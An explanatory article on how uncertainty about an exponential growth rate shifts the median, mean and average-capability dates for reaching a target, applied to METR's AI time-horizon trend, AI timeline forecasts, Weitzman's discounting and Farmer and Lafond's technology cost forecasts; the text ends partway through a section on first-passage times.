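# How uncertainty about an exponential growth rate changes the forecast date of reaching a capability target

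## Exponential trends, targets and the different meanings of a forecast date

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, as a bank balance does at a constant rate of compound interest. Several measures of technology have grown this way for years or decades. The best known is the number of transistors on a microchip, which doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Forecasters often extend such a trend until it reaches a target level, and report the date when it does. In artificial intelligence (AI), this is now a common way to estimate when systems will be able to do a given kind of work. The method needs a growth rate, which nobody knows exactly. How that uncertainty affects the forecast depends on which date the forecaster reports, and published forecasts do not always make clear which one they report.

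### The basic model

Let X(t) stand for capability at time t, X₀ for capability today and g for the growth rate, the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of capability. Exponential growth then means

X(t) = X₀ · exp(gt).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln X(t) = ln X₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g. An exponential trend therefore looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, and a forecaster can estimate g by fitting a line to the logarithms of past measurements. Capability doubles whenever gt grows by ln 2, about 0.693, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. A growth rate of 1.386 a year, for instance, gives a doubling time of six months.

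Now fix a capability target K, the level whose date of arrival is of interest. The arrival time T is the time at which X(T) = K, and solving for it gives

T = ln(K/X₀) / g = N × doubling time,

where N, the distance to the target, is the number of doublings between today's level and K. A target 1,024 times today's level lies ten doublings away, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a doubling time of six months, capability reaches it in 60 months.

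For AI, X is most often the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, chiefly in software and research, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The task length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar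 length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

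An error in today's level moves the arrival date by the same amount however far off the target is, but an error in the doubling time is multiplied by N, the number of doublings remaining. The same note from METR gives the historical error on a single model's horizon as a factor of about two in each direction. That is about one doubling, so it moves the date by about one doubling time. With ten doublings to go, a one-month error in the doubling time moves the date by ten months.

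The growth rate g is also in the denominator of T, so a decrease in g delays the date by more than an equal increase brings it forward. In the example, the arrival time is 60 months at two doublings a year. It falls to 40 months at three doublings a year and rises to 120 months at one.

### Three kinds of date, two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster who does not know g can assign probabilities to its possible values. Each value implies a particular arrival date or no arrival, so these probabilities give a distribution of arrival dates. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival. The median date is the 50th percentile, and its calculation includes the cases in which capability never reaches the target. If those cases have a total probability above one half, there is no median date.

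The mean date is the probability-weighted average of the possible arrival dates. Even a small chance of a very late arrival can make the mean much later, and any positive chance of never arriving makes it infinite.

The average-capability date is the moment when capability, averaged over the possible growth rates, reaches K. The mean date is instead the average of the times at which capability reaches K under each growth rate. Scenarios in which capability has already grown far past K greatly raise the average capability.

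Forecasters tend to use the lognormal distribution for uncertain growth rates and doubling times, which suits positive quantities that people judge in ratios ("six months, give or take a factor of two"). A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm has a normal distribution, or bell curve. The log-spread, s, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. If the median is m, the 10th and 90th percentiles are m·exp(−1.28s) and m·exp(1.28s), which lie at the same ratio below and above m. The mean is m·exp(s²/2), always higher than the median because the distribution has a long tail of large values. Dividing a constant by a lognormal quantity gives another lognormal quantity with the same log-spread. So a forecaster who puts a lognormal distribution on the doubling time also puts one on the growth rate and, for a fixed distance to the target, on the arrival time.

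All of this concerns parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the value of a constant that governs the whole path. Growth may also vary at random from one period to the next. Because of this noise, even someone who knew the long-run rate exactly could not predict the exact date. When the variations are independent, good years partly cancel bad ones, so the resulting error in the logarithm of capability grows only with the square root of elapsed time. An error in g recurs every year, so its effect grows in proportion to time. After ten years, the error from noise is about three times as large as after one year, while the error from a wrong growth rate is ten times as large.

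Forecasters who allow for noise alone will therefore tend to be overconfident about distant dates. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a blog post on statistical forecasting, lists four separate sources of uncertainty: random error, parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the past process will continue. It reports that nominal 95% intervals from one standard family of forecasting models may contain the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time, and attributes the shortfall to the sources that the intervals omit. The distinction between noise and parameter uncertainty can matter even more for a mean date. In a mathematical model of runaway AI research, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds that uncertainty about a parameter can make the expected waiting time infinite, while the model's internal randomness alone does not.

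### Three speeds and four answers

A small example shows how far apart the dates can be. The target is ten doublings away, and the forecaster gives a probability of one third to each of three doubling times: three, six and twelve months. The forecaster assumes that growth is otherwise perfectly steady.

| Doubling time | Growth rate (doublings a year) | Arrival time | Capability on the average-capability date (today = 1) |
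|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 30 months | about 3,010 |
| 6 months | 2 | 60 months | about 55 |
| 12 months | 1 | 120 months | about 7.4 |

Each arrival time is ten times the doubling time. The median is the middle one, 60 months. The forecaster gives a one-in-three chance that the target is reached before 60 months, and a two-in-three chance that it is reached at or before 60 months. The mean is (30 + 60 + 120) / 3 = 70 months.

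Another forecaster with the same beliefs might average the growth rates first and compute a single date from the result. The mean growth rate is (4 + 2 + 1) / 3, or about 2.33 doublings a year. Ten doublings at that rate take 10 / 2.33 = 4.29 years, or about 51 months. The resulting date is 19 months earlier than the mean date.

The average-capability date takes slightly more work. After t months, capability in the three worlds has multiplied by 2^(t/3), 2^(t/6) and 2^(t/12), and the average of these has to equal 1,024. Writing x for 2^(t/12) turns the condition into

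x⁴ + x² + x = 3 × 1,024 = 3,072.

The solution is x ≈ 7.41, so t = 12 × log₂(7.41), or about 35 months. By then the fast world has been past the target for more than four months and is at nearly three times the required level, while the other two are still far below it. The average reaches the target almost entirely because of the fast world, and the probability that capability has reached the target is still one in three.

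The same set of beliefs therefore gives 35, 51, 60 or 70 months, all calculated correctly. A lognormal doubling time with the same median and log-spread (s ≈ 0.57) also gives a mean date of 70 months, and dividing the distance by its mean growth rate again gives 51. The spread therefore does not come from using only three speeds.

If the forecaster had known for certain that the doubling time was six months, all of these calculations would have given 60 months. Uncertainty leaves the median at 60, raises the mean to 70, and lowers the other two answers to 51 and 35. People sometimes say that more variance in the growth rate shortens the expected arrival time, but only the 51 and the 35 fit that claim.

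The comparison with 60 months holds the median doubling time fixed, but a forecaster could just as well hold the mean growth rate or the mean doubling time fixed. If the certain forecast uses the mean growth rate of 2.33 doublings a year, it gives 51 months, and adding the three-way uncertainty makes both the median date and the mean date later. If it uses the mean doubling time of seven months, it gives 70 months, and adding the same uncertainty leaves the mean date unchanged but makes the median date ten months earlier. Whether uncertainty about growth makes a forecast earlier or later therefore depends on which date the forecaster means and what is held fixed as the uncertainty widens.

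### Why AI forecasts are exposed

The differences matter in AI because the growth rate is usually uncertain and the targets are usually more than a doubling or two away. The data series are short. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend for 2024 and 2025 to only seven frontier models. When METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, it reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Ten doublings would take 5.4 years at the first rate and 2.4 years at the second.

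The growth rate may also be changing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent part of 2026 inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A target ten years away at the old pace would be 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace and 3.3 years away at 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily narrow this range because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

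Forecasters extrapolate such rates over many doublings. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That is a little over twelve doublings, so each month of error in the doubling time shifts the date of reaching that level by about a year. The paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does not, citing data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google. He thinks extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle. If he is right, AI is further from a target in real work than benchmark results indicate, and the growth rate may be lower too.

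Extending the trend as a straight line is itself an assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, found that four differently shaped curves fitted the recent past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

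A forecast usually reaches the public as a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a full probability distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Either 2028 or 2030 would be a fair report of his view, so a reader who saw one and later the other might think he had changed his mind.

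Something close to this has happened. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the group's old most likely year with the date its new model gives when every input is set to its median value. This is another kind of date. It equals the median date in the three-speed example because the growth rate is the only uncertain input. AI Futures Project warns that the two can differ significantly in a simulation with many uncertain inputs.

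## How uncertainty about a constant growth rate moves the date

The three-speed example gave four dates from one set of beliefs. The gaps between those dates are not specific to the speeds chosen, and short proofs show why they arise. Suppose capability grows at a constant rate g, which the forecaster does not know. The distance to the target in natural-log units is D = ln(K/X₀), so the arrival time is T = D/g. For a target ten doublings away, D is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93.

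### The median date

Capability reaches the target by time t if g is at least D/t, and not otherwise. Therefore

P(T ≤ t) = P(g ≥ D/t).

The median date is the value of t that makes both sides one half. That happens when D/t equals the median growth rate, so

median T = D / median g.

Only the median of the growth rate distribution affects the median date. If one forecaster is certain that capability doubles twice a year, and another has a median of two doublings a year with an 80% interval from one to four, both have a median date 60 months away for a target ten doublings away. This still holds if growth might be zero or negative, provided that the median growth rate is positive.

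The same argument works for the other percentiles, but in reverse order. The 10th percentile of the date is D divided by the 90th percentile of the growth rate, so the early dates depend entirely on how fast the forecaster thinks growth might be. The forecaster whose interval runs from one to four doublings a year therefore gives a 10% chance of arrival by 30 months and a 90% chance by 120 months.

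A forecaster can state beliefs as growth rates or as doubling times and get the same median date, because the median doubling time is ln 2 divided by the median growth rate. The mean doubling time can't be calculated from the mean growth rate in this way. In the three-speed example, the mean doubling time was seven months, but the mean growth rate implied a doubling time of about five months.

So far, the growth rate has been the only uncertain input. Suppose the distance to the target is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 30 doublings, and the doubling time is independently equally likely to be three, six or twelve months. Multiplying the two medians gives 60 months, but the nine possible arrival times are 24, 30, 48, 60, 90, 96, 120, 180 and 360 months, and their median is 90. The two results differ because the distances are lopsided, with 30 much further above 10 than 8 is below it. If both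 inputs had independent lognormal distributions, the product of the medians would again be the median date.

### The mean date when the mean growth rate stays the same

Suppose a forecaster who was sure of two doublings a year now thinks one and three are equally likely. The mean growth rate has not changed, but the wait is now either 120 or 40 months, so the mean wait has risen from 60 months to 80.

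The same thing happens with any spread of positive growth rates. If m is the mean growth rate, some algebra shows that

1/g = 1/m − (g − m)/m² + (g − m)²/(g·m²).

Now average both sides over the possible values of g. The middle term disappears because g − m averages zero, and the last term cannot be negative. Multiplying by D gives

mean T = D/m + (D/m²) × average of (g − m)²/g,

which is at least D/m. This is Jensen's inequality: the average of an upward-curving function, here 1/g, is at least the function of the average. The formula also gives the size of the delay. When the spread is small, the delay as a fraction of D/m is roughly the variance of g divided by m². A standard deviation of 10% of the mean rate therefore lengthens the mean wait by about 1%, and one of 20% lengthens it by about 4%. For a trend that forecasters know well, the effect hardly matters.

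If the mean growth rate stays the same, more variance in the rate lengthens the expected arrival time, contrary to the common claim that it shortens it. One reason the claim can seem right is that people often picture greater uncertainty as the addition of faster scenarios, which also raises the mean rate. For example, a forecaster who moves from a certain two doublings a year to an even chance of two or four cuts the mean wait from 60 months to 45, but raises the mean growth rate to three doublings a year. A certain three doublings a year would take only 40 months, so the variance adds five months.

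### When growth might be close to zero

The possibility of very slow growth can make the mean date much later than the median. Suppose the forecaster considers every rate from zero to four doublings a year equally likely. The median rate is two, and the median date for ten doublings is still 60 months, but the mean wait is infinite.

If f(g) is the probability density of the growth rate g, the mean of 1/g is the integral of f(g)/g. If the density has a positive value c at g = 0, then the rates between a tiny number δ and a somewhat larger number ε contribute about c × ln(ε/δ) to that integral, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The mean is therefore infinite even if the forecaster gives no probability to a growth rate of exactly zero.

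A minimum growth rate would make the mean finite, but the mean would then depend heavily on the minimum chosen. The mean wait is 9.5 years if the lowest possible rate is 0.1 doublings a year, 15 years if it is 0.01, and about 21 years if it is 0.001. The median stays within two months of five years in every case. Few forecasters have an opinion on whether the slowest plausible rate is 0.01 or 0.001 doublings a year, yet that choice moves their mean date by almost six years.

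Climate economics has a similar problem. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, studied the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In his model, this warming is proportional to 1/(1 − f), where f now stands for the strength of the climate's feedbacks, so a value of f near one has the same effect as a growth rate near zero. Weitzman assumed that the density of f falls linearly to zero as f approaches one, rather than staying positive there, and found that the mean warming is finite but its variance is infinite. Likewise, if the density of the growth rate rises linearly from zero at g = 0, the mean wait is finite but its variance is infinite. Weitzman added that cut-offs can remove such an infinity, but that they leave a large number that depends on the cut-off.

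Lognormal growth rates never cause the problem, because the lognormal density falls towards zero extremely fast as g approaches zero. For the same reason, a forecaster who chooses a lognormal distribution almost rules out stagnation, perhaps without intending to. With a median of two doublings a year and a log-spread of 0.5, the chance of growth below 0.2 doublings a year is about two in a million. If all rates from zero to four were equally likely, the chance would be 5%.

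### The average-capability date

For any future time t, the capability multiple exp(gt) is convex in the growth rate g. By Jensen's inequality, average capability is therefore at least as high as it would be if growth were certain to equal its mean rate, so more variance around the same mean brings forward the date when average capability reaches the target.

The calculation is simple if g has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation v. The average of exp(gt) is then exp(mt + v²t²/2). Setting this equal to K/X₀ and taking logarithms gives

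mt + v²t²/2 = D,

and the positive solution is

t = 2D / (m + √(m² + 2v²D)).

With v = 0 this reduces to D/m. A larger v increases the denominator and makes the date earlier.

If the growth rate is normally distributed with a mean of two doublings a year and a standard deviation of one, then m is 1.386 and v is 0.693 in natural-log units. Capability averaged over the possible growth rates reaches a target ten doublings away after about 39 months. The chance that actual capability has reached the target by then is only 13%, because that would take more than three doublings a year. The median date is 60 months. The mean date is infinite, because there is a 2.3% chance that growth is zero or negative and capability never reaches the target.

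The term v²t²/2 also makes average capability curve upward on a logarithmic chart, even though every possible path is a straight line. A chart that averages many forecasts can therefore appear to show accelerating growth when no forecaster expects it.

With a lognormal growth rate, average capability is infinite at every future date, so the average-capability date is meaningless. The probability of very high growth rates shrinks as g rises, but for any t above zero the multiple exp(gt) eventually grows faster than that probability shrinks. A simpler example shows how a small chance of very fast growth can dominate the average. Suppose a forecaster is almost certain of two doublings a year but allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred doublings a year. Average capability reaches 1,024 times today's level in about two and a half months, when there is a 99.9% chance that capability has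 risen by only about 32%. The median date remains 60 months from today.

### The lognormal case

The median and mean dates have simple formulas when the growth rate is lognormal. The doubling time and the arrival time are then also lognormal, and their logarithms have the same standard deviation, s, as the logarithm of the growth rate. Each mean is therefore exp(s²/2) times its median.

Suppose a forecaster first treats the arrival time as known to be 60 months, then adds uncertainty about the growth rate. The effect on the forecast depends on which quantity they keep fixed. If they keep the mean growth rate fixed, the median growth rate falls by a factor of exp(s²/2), so the median wait rises by that factor. The mean wait is longer than the median wait by the same factor, so it rises by a factor of exp(s²) in total. Similar steps give the other rows of the table. The last four columns show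 the dates in months for a log-spread of 0.5, which corresponds to an 80% interval from about half the median to almost twice the median.

| What the forecaster holds fixed | Median wait multiplied by | Mean wait multiplied by | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth rate | exp(s²/2) | exp(s²) | 36 | 68 | 77 | 129 |
| Median growth rate (and so median doubling time) | 1 | exp(s²/2) | 32 | 60 | 68 | 114 |
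| Mean doubling time | exp(−s²/2) | 1 | 28 | 53 | 60 | 100 |

The changes grow quickly as uncertainty widens because the exponents contain s². At a log-spread of 1, an 80% interval around a median doubling time of six months runs from 1.7 to 22 months. Holding the mean growth rate fixed gives a median wait of 99 months and a mean of 163. Holding the mean doubling time fixed leaves the mean wait at 60 months and lowers the median to 36.

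Each choice suits a different kind of estimate. An expert who puts the doubling time at "six months, give or take a factor of two" has stated a median. Averaging several published doubling times gives a mean doubling time. Fitting a trend line to the logarithm of capability gives an estimate of the growth rate itself, usually with symmetric margins of error, so the estimate is both the mean and the median growth rate. Forecasters often switch between these without noticing. In the table, the same 60-month starting point and the same log-spread can give median dates 15 months apart, depending on the choice.

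The 10th percentile comes before 60 months in every row. Even when the mean growth rate stays fixed, so that both the median and the mean date move later, the added uncertainty makes an early arrival more likely. In this sense, the common claim is often true. When the median date is fixed, every percentile below the 50th moves earlier and every one above it moves later. Two forecasts with the same median of 60 months can therefore give different chances of arrival within two years, about 3% at a log-spread of 0.5 and 18% at a log-spread of 1.

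### Errors in the doubling time and in the target

The wait T is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so a 10% longer doubling time makes the wait 10% longer. A 10% higher growth rate shortens the wait by 9%, but a 10% lower rate lengthens it by slightly more, 11%.

The date depends on the target only through its logarithm, so an error in the target adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, just as an error in today's level does. A target ten times higher adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings, which is 20 months if the doubling time is six months. This extra time is a smaller share of the wait when the original target is further away. If that target is ten doublings away, a tenfold error in it shifts the date as much as a 33% error in the doubling time. If it is twenty doublings away, the equivalent error is 17%.

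This insensitivity is useful because forecasters may disagree about a target by far more than a factor of two. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, points out in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Even if one forecaster's target horizon is a thousand times another's, their dates differ by only about ten doublings. At six months per doubling, that is five years, which is still a large disagreement.

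If the forecaster widens the range for the number of doublings needed to reach the target evenly on both sides, the mean date does not change, because the wait is proportional to that number. Widening the range for the growth rate in the same way makes the mean date later.

### Weitzman's uncertain discount rates

Economists use the same mathematics to value costs and benefits in the distant future. At a discount rate of r, a dollar received t years from now is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, and exp(−rt) is called the discount factor. Over a century, the discount factor is very sensitive to r, and nobody knows what r will be over that time.

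Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging the discount factors across scenarios rather than the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. At the average rate of 4%, a benefit of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $18 today. But it is worth $368 at 1% and about $1 at 7%, for an average of $184. A single rate of about 1.7% would give the same value.

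In this example the effective discount rate falls from the 4% average to 3.1% after ten years, 1.3% after fifty, and barely above 1% after a hundred. Weitzman proved that in the long run it always approaches the lowest rate in any of the scenarios. In his proof, the effective rate at each date is an average of the possible rates, with each scenario weighted by its probability times its discount factor. Compound interest shrinks the discount factors of the high-rate scenarios fastest, so eventually almost all the weight is on the lowest-rate scenario.

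Average capability follows the same formula with the sign reversed. Each growth rate is weighted by its probability times exp(gt), so over time the weight shifts to the fastest scenario and the effective growth rate rises towards the highest possible rate. In the three-speed example, the effective rate starts at 2.33 doublings a year and reaches about 3.96 by the time average capability meets the target.

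The mean wait also has a counterpart in discounting: the value today of a payment of one dollar a year forever, which is 1/r dollars at a discount rate of r. Uncertainty about r raises the average of this value for the same reason that uncertainty about g lengthens the mean wait, and the average becomes infinite if r has a positive density at zero.

Weitzman's result requires errors in the rate to persist, because independent yearly variations would largely cancel. He pointed out that even if interest rates tend to return to a long-run average, our estimate of that average is uncertain, which is the same kind of parameter uncertainty we have about growth rates. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to measure how far persistent uncertainty lowers the appropriate rate for distant events. The idea has also affected policy. According to Freeman,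 Groom and Pizer, Britain and France have replaced a constant discount rate with one that declines over time.

Averaging discount factors makes sense when the aim is to find what an uncertain future payment is worth now. An investor who wants to know what a dollar saved today will be worth on average in a century would instead average exp(rt), which moves the effective rate towards the highest possible one. Economists have argued about how to interpret such conflicts in papers such as *Should We Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?*. For capability, averaging exp(gt) makes sense if the benefit or harm rises in proportion to capability. If it depends on whether capability has crossed a threshold, the average can be badly misleading, as the example with one chance in a thousand shows.

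### Choosing which date to use

The right summary depends on the decision. A government that will pay for a monitoring programme every year until AI reaches some target needs the mean date, because its expected total cost is the yearly cost multiplied by the mean wait. It therefore can't ignore the slow scenarios. A regulator who wants a safeguard in place before the target arrives needs an early percentile, chosen according to how much risk of being late is acceptable. The median suits someone who wants the date by which arrival is as likely as not. For a project that takes five years, the probability that the target arrives within five years is more useful than any of these dates.

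In *Broad Timelines*, the Forethought essay that described Kokotajlo's forecast, Ord argues for using the whole distribution. He is forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. His range is this wide mainly because well-informed experts disagree, and he thinks a narrow forecast gives too little weight to the chance that some of them see the matter more clearly. He adds that many of these experts have wide distributions themselves.

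Ord thinks that giving a single year misleads almost everyone who hears it. If a forecaster gives a median of four years, most people will understand something like three to five. He would rather tell a policymaker that nobody knows, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for arrival in that term would probably be wrong about the timing.

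The essay gives the example of deciding whether to write a book. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone planning from his median alone would have treated transformative AI as well over five years away and made no deduction.

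Some readers objected that Ord's target combines several milestones. AI might double the pace of science years before or after it becomes able to take over the world, so each event would need its own distribution. Ord replied that precise milestones have their own problems. The date when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs, for example, may depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which has little to do with the dangers he cares about. His reply is reasonable for a deadline, but part of the width of his interval may come from the definition of the target rather than from uncertainty about the speed of progress.

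Another reader accepted most of the essay but still thought that most people should work on the assumption that AI will arrive soon, because early arrival would be more dangerous and a world that still resembles the present one is easier to plan for. This argument is about how much good an action does in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this leverage, distinguishes it from the scenario's probability, and doubts that it is higher if AI arrives early.

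Leverage can change a plan without changing the forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, and work aimed at that case would do three times as much good if arrival is early as work aimed at later arrival would do if arrival is late. The early case then accounts for about 43% of the expected good from both kinds of work, although its probability is still 20%. Reporting a date based on the 43% would mix a forecast with a judgment about priorities.

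Ord agrees that early arrival deserves extra attention and thinks governments give it too little. But in the interview with Wiblin, he rejects the advice to take on only projects that will produce results in the next year or two. He thinks the risk that AI comes first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even a half, but the project would still be the better choice if it could do ten times as much good as a quicker one.

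## Random fluctuations: Moore's law and other technology trends

Technologies improve faster in some years than in others, and occasionally get worse. The constant-rate model leaves out this noise. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost records for many products, some going back decades, to measure the noise and test how well past trends would have predicted later costs.

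### Costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of yearly costs, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Most are for chemicals, but the list also includes transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, beer and milk. Costs halved about every ten months for DNA sequencing, every 17 months for transistors, every seven years for solar modules and every 35 years for milk. A falling cost can be modeled like a rising capability, with the sign of the growth rate reversed.

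Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The drift corresponds to the growth rate g. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the technology continues from its new, higher cost. An ordinary trend line fitted to the same data assumes instead that the cost soon returns to the line. They found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

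To test the model, they made forecasts as if from a past date. They estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the five yearly changes before that date, forecast the cost in each later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the recorded costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

### Noise and parameter uncertainty in the forecast error

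Suppose the forecast looks τ years ahead and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data. (In this section m is a number of years, not a mean growth rate.) Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly shock, and suppose that shocks in different years are independent. The error in the forecast of the logarithm has two causes. One is the sum of the τ shocks still to come, which has variance σ²τ. The other is the error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The same error recurs in each of the τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

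variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket comes from noise, and the τ²/m comes from parameter uncertainty. The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. At longer horizons, parameter uncertainty contributes more than noise. Its share of the variance is τ/(τ + m), so in a 20-year forecast from five years of data, 80% of the error variance comes from uncertainty about the drift.

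Measuring more often doesn't improve the estimate of the drift. The average of the m yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel. Monthly data over the same five years would help to measure the noise but would give the same estimate of the drift. METR's series of time horizons starts in 2019, and some forecasters use only the faster trend since 2024. If AI progress behaves like a random walk, uncertainty about the drift causes most of the error in forecasts that extend that recent trend more than two or three years ahead, however many models METR tests.

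With little data, σ is uncertain too. Farmer and Lafond divided each squared error by the estimated variance of the shocks. Uncertainty in that estimate raises the expected ratio by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is five. It also gives the scaled errors a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

### How well the formula worked

The errors in the 6,391 forecasts grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. A typical error was therefore about 1.4 times the predicted size.

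Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between neighbouring years. In their revised model, each yearly change includes the new shock plus a fraction of the previous year's shock. A fraction of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every distance from one to 20 years, but they chose 0.63 to produce this match, which makes it weaker evidence for the model. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value as too low to explain the errors. The series are short, however, so the direct estimates are unreliable. The growth of the errors with τ is better evidence for the model, because a single fraction had to fit all 20 forecast distances.

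Errors also shrank as the length of the record, m, increased to 16 years, by about as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If growth rates had been changing often, older data would have been less useful.

One weakness is that Farmer and Lafond removed technologies whose cost did not fall significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would pass that test. The results therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and probably understate the risk that a promising trend fails.

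They used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 33 years of data. The median forecast fell by about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, reaching about $0.30 in 2023 (in 2013 dollars). The forecast gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 module cost at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which is somewhat below the median and well inside the error bars.

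### Later tests

The earlier *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the error formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those from a simple exponential trend, even though they assumed future production was known. Production usually grows exponentially too, so the two methods tend to give the same answer. Nearly all the 51 technologies had been in Farmer and Lafond's set, so the study is not an independent check of the original result.

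Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made as of various past years, with costs in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight error in the opposite direction, with costs falling more slowly than forecast at the longest forecast horizons. The two results don't support any general correction. The six technologies came from one industry and were all checked in the same year, so they may have benefited from the same good luck.

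Some forecasting models pass tests that barely depend on parameter uncertainty. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later data fell inside the prediction intervals. But in a random walk with drift, error in the estimated drift accounts for only 8% of the error variance of a four-year forecast based on 44 years of data.

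Researchers still use the method. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses cost forecasts of this kind to argue that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions. Baumgärtner and Farmer took their error bars from Farmer and Lafond, and report that renewable costs have typically fallen within the 95% intervals of the method's earlier forecasts. They also found that a single exponential trend would not capture the cost of wind power. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, so the total approaches a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Wind power would never reach a cost target below that floor, however steadily turbines improved.

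### When a noisy trend first reaches the target

Farmer and Lafond forecast the range of likely costs on a chosen date. Forecasting when a target is first reached requires a different calculation, because a noisy trend can cross the target and then fall back. In one of their examples, solar modules compete with a technology that costs a third as much and on average does not improve. The chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after 11 years, however noisy the other technology is. But solar might become cheaper in year nine and lose its lead by year 11, so the chance that it has been cheaper at least once reaches 50% before year 11.

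Suppose that the logarithm of capability has a known positive drift g and continuous, independent noise. The time at which it first covers the distance D to the target then has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

f(t) = D / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(D − gt)² / (2σ²t)).

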